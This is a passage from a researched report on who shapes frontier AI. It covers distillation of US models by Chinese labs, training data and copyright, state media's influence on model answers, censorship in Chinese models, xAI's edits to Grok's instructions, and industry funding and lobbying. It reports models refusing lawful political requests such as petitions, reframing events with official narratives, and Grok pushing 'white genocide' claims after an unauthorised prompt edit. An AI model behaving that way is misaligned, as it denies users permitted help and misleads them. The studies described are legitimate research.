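Distillation makes it harder for a leader to keep valuable data to itself. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on them. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to companies short of compute because they pay for a difficult answer once and can use it repeatedly.

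On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that the agencies considered distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the allegations include DeepSeek using distillation to produce synthetic data for its R1 model and Moonshot training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Associated Press (2026) reported that China rejected the agencies' claims. In July its commerce ministry had said that many American companies also distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

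People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the first supports tighter restrictions and the second reflects well on Chinese engineers.

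ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The difference of about seven months also includes what Chinese labs learn from published research, stolen secrets and efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, so distillation alone must account for less than that. On this estimate, Chinese labs could build models about as good as last year's American ones without any of this help. They seem to be held back more by a lack of large-scale compute and capital, which Kyle Chan named as the industry's particular constraints in written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026.

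Distillation uses little data compared with pretraining. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Just Security reports. Even if each exchange were 10,000 tokens long, the total would be 160 billion tokens, or 1.6% of a 10-trillion-token training set. If distillation helps as much as the US government believes, these examples must be worth far more per token than ordinary text. The Chinchilla formula can't account for that difference because it measures data only by the number of tokens.

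The leading labs have some ways to resist distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but a Chinese specialist told Caixin that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law defines distillation clearly. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as labs get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Labs can also turn customers away. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, citing distillation as one reason. In this case, concern about data helped change who may use the system, which is one of the five decisions.

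### Better algorithms, or better data?

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Labs normally keep such figures secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning, though another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

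McCandlish used the figure to argue for a lower regulatory threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so he was not trying to escape regulation. If he is right, a company can't expect to lead just by holding the most text.

But "algorithmic progress" often means any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, which can include better data. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher did as well on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and the commenter found no algorithm in DeepMind's paper that obviously explained this. The later models were trained on a public collection called the Pile, while DeepMind had assembled its own, so better selection of text is a plausible cause. A lab's skill in choosing and cleaning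 text may matter more than the amount it holds.

Better algorithms don't remove the need for compute, either. Many algorithmic improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*), and researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) models the rate of progress as proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In that model, doubling compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%. The equation has no term for data, which would be strange if data were the main bottleneck.

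### Publishers, courts and closed websites

Developers pay for some text. In 2024 News Corp agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI, reportedly for more than $250 million over five years, and Reddit agreed to supply its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Spread evenly, the News Corp deal costs OpenAI about $50 million a year, or 1% of what Epoch AI estimates it spent on research compute in 2024. In Emerson's terms, a single publisher has little power over a lab that can get similar text elsewhere, but all publishers together would have much more if the law let them refuse use of their text.

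American judges have given copyright owners only partial control over the use of their work in training. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, but not keep a library of pirated copies. By his reasoning, an author can make a lab pay for a copy of a book but can't stop it from training on that copy. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. This was a third of its estimated revenue for 2025, but only about eight days' revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case in Meta's favour because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that in many cases companies would have to pay for training material. Neither ruling binds other courts.

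Many websites have tried to keep developers out altogether. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined about 14,000 web domains. They found that within a single year, websites had put at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, off limits to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. These restrictions are requests that a crawler can ignore. They probably hurt new companies most, since older developers already have copies of the pages.

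Copyright and closed websites raise the cost of entry but don't determine which lab leads. A rich lab can afford licences and settlements, while a small one may have to do without the text or risk a lawsuit.

### The data that are hard to get now

Records of people using agents are the data most likely to give their holder a lasting advantage. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model by applying reinforcement learning to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at lower cost, according to AI Daily Brief's *Anthropic Accidentally Revealed Their Most Powerful Model Ever* (2026). Intercom, which sells customer-service software, reportedly used a similar approach to outperform GPT-5.4, with 65% fewer invented facts. The newsletter attributes these results to the companies' records of their customers' work.

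This is weak evidence, because such comparisons tend to favour a company's own speciality, and reinforcement learning might have worked nearly as well on tasks that Cursor had bought. At most, the examples suggest that usage records can make a cheaper model competitive in one kind of work, not that Cursor or Intercom could build the best general-purpose model.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | How hard it is to replace |
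|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who has copied it | Easy, except for sites that have since closed |
| Books and journalism | Authors and publishers | Fairly easy for a lab that can pay |
| Answers from the best models | The leading labs and, in part, their customers | Hard for a follower that relies on distillation |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Labs and specialist suppliers | Possible at a price |
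| Records of agents at work | Companies that run the agents | Hard, because a rival needs customers of its own |
| Police, medical and tax records | Mostly governments | Very hard, but general models seem to manage without them |

Tasks with checkable answers are expensive to make, but several labs can use the same ones. ChinaTalk describes Chinese labs training on the same environments as American labs, at lower cost. Usage records are harder to share. If the feedback argument is right, labs with popular agents should pull ahead of equally rich and skilled labs without them, and stay ahead even when both can buy the same tasks.

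Who holds these records depends on who runs the product. When a programmer uses Claude through Cursor, Cursor can see which changes the programmer keeps. Anthropic can see this when the programmer uses its own tool, Claude Code, and may be allowed to train on it. Access to this data gives labs a reason to sell finished agents themselves, even where supplying models to other companies would earn as much.

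## Whether those who control text and training shape what models say

Text can affect what a model says, even if exclusive data does not decide which lab leads. A chatbot's answer about a government depends on the text available for it to learn from, how the developer trained it, and the instructions the developer adds when people use it. Different people control each of these. A government can publish large numbers of its own articles online, a lab's researchers choose which answers to reward, and an employee with access to the code can rewrite the instructions in minutes.

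### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on the supply of text. Five of its six studies concern China, where the government scripts some newspaper articles, so researchers can trace its wording.

Researchers gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set of web pages. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped with the state articles so heavily that copying was the likely explanation. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government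 or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other sites first.

The documents matching state text were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When Waight and colleagues also searched for copies of Wikipedia's text, the ratio fell to 12.

Companies rarely disclose their training sets, so the second study tested commercial models for traces of the same material. The researchers took 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and gave each model the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they did common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state phrases were not easier to guess, so the models had probably seen them in training.

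In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and further trained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and ordinary Chinese web pages. When asked in Chinese about China's politics, a copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

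This shows that such text can change a model's answers, but the effect in commercial models may be much smaller. Text tends to influence a model more when it comes late in training, as the scripted articles did here. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could dilute their effect.

The fourth study therefore put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each question had been in. For GPT-3.5, nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that weren't about China; 50% would mean no difference. When AI models judged the answers to questions about China, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth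 study found the same pattern in answers to questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

People writing in Chinese might praise China more than people writing in English, even without state scripting. The Llama experiment partly addresses this possibility, because scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese text. But it doesn't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from the state.

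The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so local media supply much of the text in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable models' answers about its rulers were in its own language, compared with English. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison, and it did not appear in questions about other countries, so it isn't just that some languages sound more positive. But this is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways, including what their citizens believe and dare to write.

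### Newer models, and the question of intent

The models in these studies were mostly from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the main tests on current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed many more of the state phrases. The project's *Cross-National Audit* reports that the re-run now drops any question that a model refused in either language. This barely affects the results for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its results leave out a third of them, presumably the most sensitive.

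Waight and her co-authors write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models in the past. China's propaganda officials were writing for Chinese readers. If the researchers are right about the mechanism, those officials changed what American models say without owning or regulating the companies and, as far as anyone knows, without having the models in mind. This could have happened without any decision by OpenAI or Anthropic. State text therefore seems to determine part of what models say, but there is no sign that it changed what developers wanted them to say.

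Governments now have a reason to try to shape what models say deliberately, and Western publishers may be making this easier. The advocacy think tank FDD (2026) points out that most major news sites block AI companies' crawlers or charge for access, while state media are free. This also affects chatbots that search the web before answering, since they tend to cite pages their users can open. Withdrawing articles protects a newspaper's copyright but leaves state media with a larger share of the news that is still available to models.

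### Do models share their makers' politics?

Developers can reinforce or counteract what a model absorbs from text by selecting the text or by rewarding some answers over others. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested whether models differ accordingly. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. The request did not mention ideology. In a separate conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was.

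Models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West rated political figures differently, and so did the same models in different languages. American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese differed most over Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, whom the American models rated higher. The Chinese models mostly preferred Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

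The study's title goes further than this. Buyl and colleagues measured the models' views but not their builders' views, and they say they did not try to identify causes. Their comparison of American models also fits badly with the idea that owners' politics explain the differences. Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, and xAI's Grok preferred figures associated with national sovereignty. But the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. Few people would group Anthropic's Dario Amodei with xAI's Elon Musk politically. The tests took place in late 2024, before Musk's best-known attempts to change Grok's answers.

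Alibaba's model was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, while Baidu's was more favourable to China and Russia, although both companies operate under the same Chinese law. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba wants its models to do well abroad while Baidu builds for the Chinese market, so commercial aims may influence what models say within the limits the law sets.

### What Chinese models refuse

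Refusals are easier to attribute to a developer than a favourable tone, because models don't learn to refuse just from web text. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the start-up BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and the older ChatGLM 10%. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 3%. DeepSeek also got the essential facts completely wrong in about 22% of its answers, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

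Pan and Xu tested some innocent explanations for the refusals. If Chinese training text caused them, the language of the question should matter a great deal, but it mattered less than the country the model came from, though it had some effect. If Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious, they should also refuse harmless questions more often than other models do, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics.

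Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition, and varied only the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models tested were ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi.

| Where the request was set | Refused by four Chinese models | Refused by four US models |
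|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Since the requests were otherwise identical, general caution can't explain the difference between the rows. But the American models were also more cautious about China, perhaps because organising a petition there can be dangerous for the user. Chinese censorship may therefore not account for all of the 86.1%.

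The Chinese models refused 60% of requests that involved organising people and 33% of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused organising requests more often even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors also focused on organising, deleting posts that might bring people together while allowing a good deal of criticism. The models were more restrictive, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. They could usually tell the two kinds of request apart when asked to classify them, so confusing the two does not explain why they refused criticism. A developer that expects more trouble from one bad answer than from a needless refusal has a reason to make its model refuse more than necessary.

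### From refusing to reframing

Counting refusals misses models that answer fluently but give the official version of events. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals and such answers separately. One answer described tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a military parade. The study covered nine open-weight models that can interpret images, including four generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Two AI judges assessed all 21,708 answers, which concerned subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan.

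| Model | Refused | Advanced the official narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Alibaba built all four models after China's 2023 content rules took effect, so neither a new owner nor a new law explains the change. The later models are somewhat larger, and the typical answer became about four times as long, which leaves more room for an official phrase. Alibaba's staff may also have learned to satisfy regulators without annoying users. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

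Asking in Chinese raised the share of answers with official framing from about 6% to 16% across all nine models, and the share rose for each model, including the two from outside China. The effect of a model's origin was less certain. Official framing was about three times as common in Chinese models as in foreign ones according to the main AI judge's ratings, but about 1.6 times as common according to those of the second judge and the human experts. The experts often disagreed with each other about what counted as official framing.

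### Owner, language or law?

Comparing one model's answers in two languages holds the owner and the country constant. The differences that Waight and Yang found in American and European models therefore come from the text or from training that varied by language, and Chinese law is an unlikely cause. Comparing two models in the same language holds the language constant while the owner and country vary. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of their questions, in Chinese and in English, so something about who built R1, and where, clearly matters as well.

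Chinese AI companies differ enough in ownership to test whether the owner explains what their models refuse. The four Chinese models in Liu's experiment came from two large technology companies, a start-up with venture investors and a lab that one man controls. They refused 86.1% of the China requests on average. Even if three of them refused every request, the fourth must have refused at least 44%, about twice the average for the American models. Companies with such different owners probably wouldn't all have chosen to refuse so often without something else in common.

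The law is the obvious candidate, and some direct evidence supports it. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese internet regulator's account of an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025. According to the regulator, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted stricter standards for collecting web pages, and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The regulator had an interest in reporting success, but it named companies and specific changes, which few other claims about state influence on AI do. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study that predated the content rules. Pan and Xu caution that it was developed at a university, which may instead explain why it refused less.

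None of these studies randomly assigned a law or an owner to a lab, so they can't measure how much each contributes. A better test would compare two versions of one Chinese company's model, one built for users in China and the other for users abroad. If only the domestic version refused, it would be hard to dispute that the law was the cause.

The restrictions can also spread beyond China. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to models distilled from R1. This suggests that DeepSeek's training built at least some of the censorship into the model, so it does not come only from a filter on the company's website. An American company that builds on a Chinese open-weight model may therefore inherit some refusals that no American law requires.

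### Grok's changing instructions

Most chatbots have a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Users normally don't see it. A developer can change it without retraining the model, and xAI has done so repeatedly with Grok.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change was made at about 3:15 a.m., according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee made it, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the employee bypassed the company's review process. If xAI's account is true, one person briefly controlled what Grok said on a political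 topic without formal authority to do so.

The July 2025 changes to Grok are better evidence about the owner's influence, because Musk had announced what he wanted. He complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. New instructions told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and Fortune (2025) reports that it then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper put the same 41 political questions to Grok over time. By 11 July, answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025).

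Musk got much of what he asked for within days, so this is one of the clearest cases of an owner changing one of the five decisions. But it doesn't show whether his influence came from owning xAI or from running it, since a chief executive with no shares could have ordered the same edit.

Musk also got results he presumably didn't want. After an update late on 7 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" for much of the next day. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed outdated instructions, which told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours. According to Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the period just after this incident was the only exception to a rightward trend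 that had begun in May.

That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some contested questions. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI treated this as a fault and added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. So an owner's public statements could affect his company's model without anyone intending it.

### Grok since then

xAI has made politics part of its marketing. In early 2026 a spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Independent tests give a more mixed picture. The Washington Post found in June 2026 that 33% of Grok's answers leaned right and 40% leaned left, compared with 3% and 80% for ChatGPT. These figures come from The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*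 (2026), a conservative outlet's summary. Grok was far to the right of its rivals, but a year of its owner's efforts had not made it consistently conservative.

A study by the design studio Convovo found a much larger gap that autumn when it asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American election races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. Forcing a choice can exaggerate a small preference, because a model that leans only slightly towards one party may still pick it every time. Both chatbots declined to recommend anyone when asked the same question in their ordinary consumer apps.

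The researchers accessed the models through the companies' developer interfaces, so the instructions in the consumer apps are unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in training or in the sources the models searched might explain it. Grok cited X, which belongs to the same corporate group, in 41% of its answers. ChatGPT often drew on the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, which all have content partnerships with OpenAI. An owner's other businesses and a lab's data deals can therefore influence political answers without anyone writing a political instruction.

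### Washington's order on political bias

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, a model is neutral if its developers don't intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A supplier can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, and doesn't have to reveal the model's weights. A supplier that loses its contract for breaking the terms may have to pay for removing the model. In December 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

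Some companies changed their practice around this time. OpenAI published a method for measuring political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic released its own test of even-handedness in November. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable bias. That figure is compatible with the Washington Post's 80% because OpenAI counted all kinds of conversation, while the newspaper asked only about politics. The choice of test therefore matters a lot under an order that accepts test results as evidence.

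The order probably did not cause these changes. Meta said in April 2025, three months before the order, that it was trying to reduce the left-leaning bias of its Llama models. Companies may have been responding to Trump's election, to conservative customers or to a problem they already wanted to fix. The threat of losing federal sales was also weak, since OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for $1 in August 2025. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic gave companies a better reason to worry about what the government might do if it was unhappy with them.

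Researchers could better measure the order's effect by asking public models the same questions before and after it, and by including models from companies that don't sell to the government. The order leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral. Buyl and colleagues consider neutrality so poorly defined that rules requiring it are open to political abuse. The Chinese rules are far more prescriptive, and the refusals they seem to have produced are much easier to detect.

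### Why answers are easier to control than capabilities

xAI changed Grok's answers with a few lines of text and could reverse the change the next day. Choosing which capability to pursue, by contrast, can commit a large part of a lab's compute for months, and researchers who disagree may leave. A lab that runs a longer safety test can lose its lead. Competition also puts much less pressure on a model's political answers than on the pace of development. Someone who can control what a model says may have met no serious resistance, so that control is weak evidence of what would happen if the same person tried to slow the lab down.

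DeepSeek has followed the official limits on political speech more closely than the guidance to use Chinese chips. Obeying the speech rules did it little harm in its home market, whereas staying with chips that reportedly performed badly could have delayed its next model.

Knowing who supplies the text tells us even less about the other decisions. Scripted news can make a model more favorable to a government, but it doesn't affect how many chips a lab buys or when it releases a model. Safety limits are a partial exception, because developers use much the same training to make models refuse political requests as dangerous ones. A regulator that can enforce one kind of refusal could probably enforce the other. Making a lab hold back a finished model would be harder, because that costs the lab much more than refusing a few questions.

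Control over what a model says can also limit what people can do with it. For example, a Chinese model might refuse to help someone organise a lawful petition in Shanghai but help with the same petition in Canada.

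## Studies of company money in research and in politics

AI companies also try to influence people outside the company by funding research that regulators rely on and by paying lobbyists, and some of their executives and investors finance election campaigns. The sums are fairly easy to find, but their effects are much harder to establish.

### Industry's share of AI research

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) traces how AI research moved from universities to companies. Companies hired about 20% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and about 70% in 2020. Their share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In 2021, the average industry model was 29 times as large as the average academic one.

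Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has newer figures, which differ greatly depending on what one counts.

| Measure | Industry's share |
|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 91.6% (87 of 95) |
| AI papers worldwide, 2024 | 11.5% |
| AI papers from the United States, 2024 | About a quarter |
| The 100 most-cited AI papers | 19 in 2022, 6 in 2024 |

Universities still write most of the papers, but they produced only one notable model by themselves in 2025. Industry's fall among the most-cited papers is smaller than Stanford HAI's count suggests. Stanford HAI credits six of the top 100 papers in 2024 to industry, but Google alone contributed to seven, so some company work must be in another category, probably joint papers with universities. Companies also disclose less now, and the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models did not release their training code.

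New AI PhDs may be shifting from industry to academia. According to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new graduates went into academia instead of industry. This presumably refers to the additional graduates, not all of them. Those who go into academia will have far less compute than they would in industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Both sums now look small compared with what Anthropic spends on compute in a single quarter.

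### Do companies study different things?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research at six leading American universities. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used an OpenAI model to help pick out the 1,178 on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to bias.

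Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise after a model's release, such as misinformation, persuasion or medical uses. The universities' share was only 6%, so company employment can't be the main reason for the neglect. The main reason may be a lack of data, since the companies rarely let outsiders see how people use their models. By raw count, about 15% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with about 12% of the universities', which suggests that companies don't avoid the whole subject. They may, however, study their products' harms and not publish the results.

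Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded them. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no funding.

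The fields that papers cited differed little by funding source. Ten fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in publicly funded papers and 72% in unfunded ones. Part of this gap may come from the choice of fields, because Gnewuch and Ruas seem to have picked the ten that company-funded papers cite most. They also call company-funded research insular, but publicly funded and unfunded papers were more strongly skewed towards citing papers in their own funding category. They write that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but they misread a correlation of 0.133, which would explain about 1.8%.

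### Changing topics or choosing researchers

The clearest sign of a tilt comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified them in only 20%. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. In the other three topics, including mental health, they were about as common as expected.

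*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how a company can skew a field without persuading anyone to change topic, by supporting honest researchers whose work already suits it. A social media company, for example, would presumably prefer researchers to study its users' choices rather than its product. Suppose 50 researchers study users, 50 study platform design, and each publishes one paper a year. If the company's money lets 20 of the first group publish two, papers about users rise from 50% to 58% of the total.

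Bak-Coleman and colleagues' figures fit this account quite well. A tenth of the authors received 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration, so companies evidently kept going back to the same people. But a researcher who has depended on a company for ten years may have learned which questions to avoid. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause. Industry money may also widen a researcher's choices. According to *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Gulbrandsen and Smeby found in 2005 that academics with industry funding published more and could take up more novel topics. Productive academics may simply attract more funding, though.

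None of these studies compared researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, which would be a better test. If the two groups' topics were similar beforehand and diverged afterwards, the money would be the likely cause.

For frontier AI, company funding of research probably affects the five decisions indirectly, because the labs do most of the work on their own models. Outside research matters mainly because it informs regulators when they set safety limits. If companies fund work on testing and nobody funds work on harms after release, regulators will know less about those harms, even if the money doesn't change any researcher's work.

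### Lobbying totals

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the US government. The third-quarter figures below come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The nine-month totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are the sum of these and the half-year figures in Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026).

| Company | July–September 2026 | January–September 2026 |
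|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each set their own record for lobbying spending in the quarter, though Nvidia's figures aren't strictly comparable because it uses a different accounting method. Anthropic's spending has grown considerably since 2023, when it first registered to lobby and, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), spent at least $50,000 in a quarter. Its spending in the record quarter equalled about 17 minutes of its revenue. But Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

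These filings are good evidence of companies' lobbying efforts, but not of their influence. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared expense doesn't show whether the company got what it wanted. A bill's appearance in a filing also doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed it.

### The New York primary

Far more money went into elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races. In 2026, two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its large donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor. Public First wants stricter rules. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic,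 according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that both AI companies describe the committees as independent of them.

They spent the most against each other in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI transparency law. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts the spending by AI committees at more than $27 million. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores. Other groups spent over $19 million supporting him, including more than $13 million from a Public First committee that Anthropic indirectly funds. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 35% to 39%.

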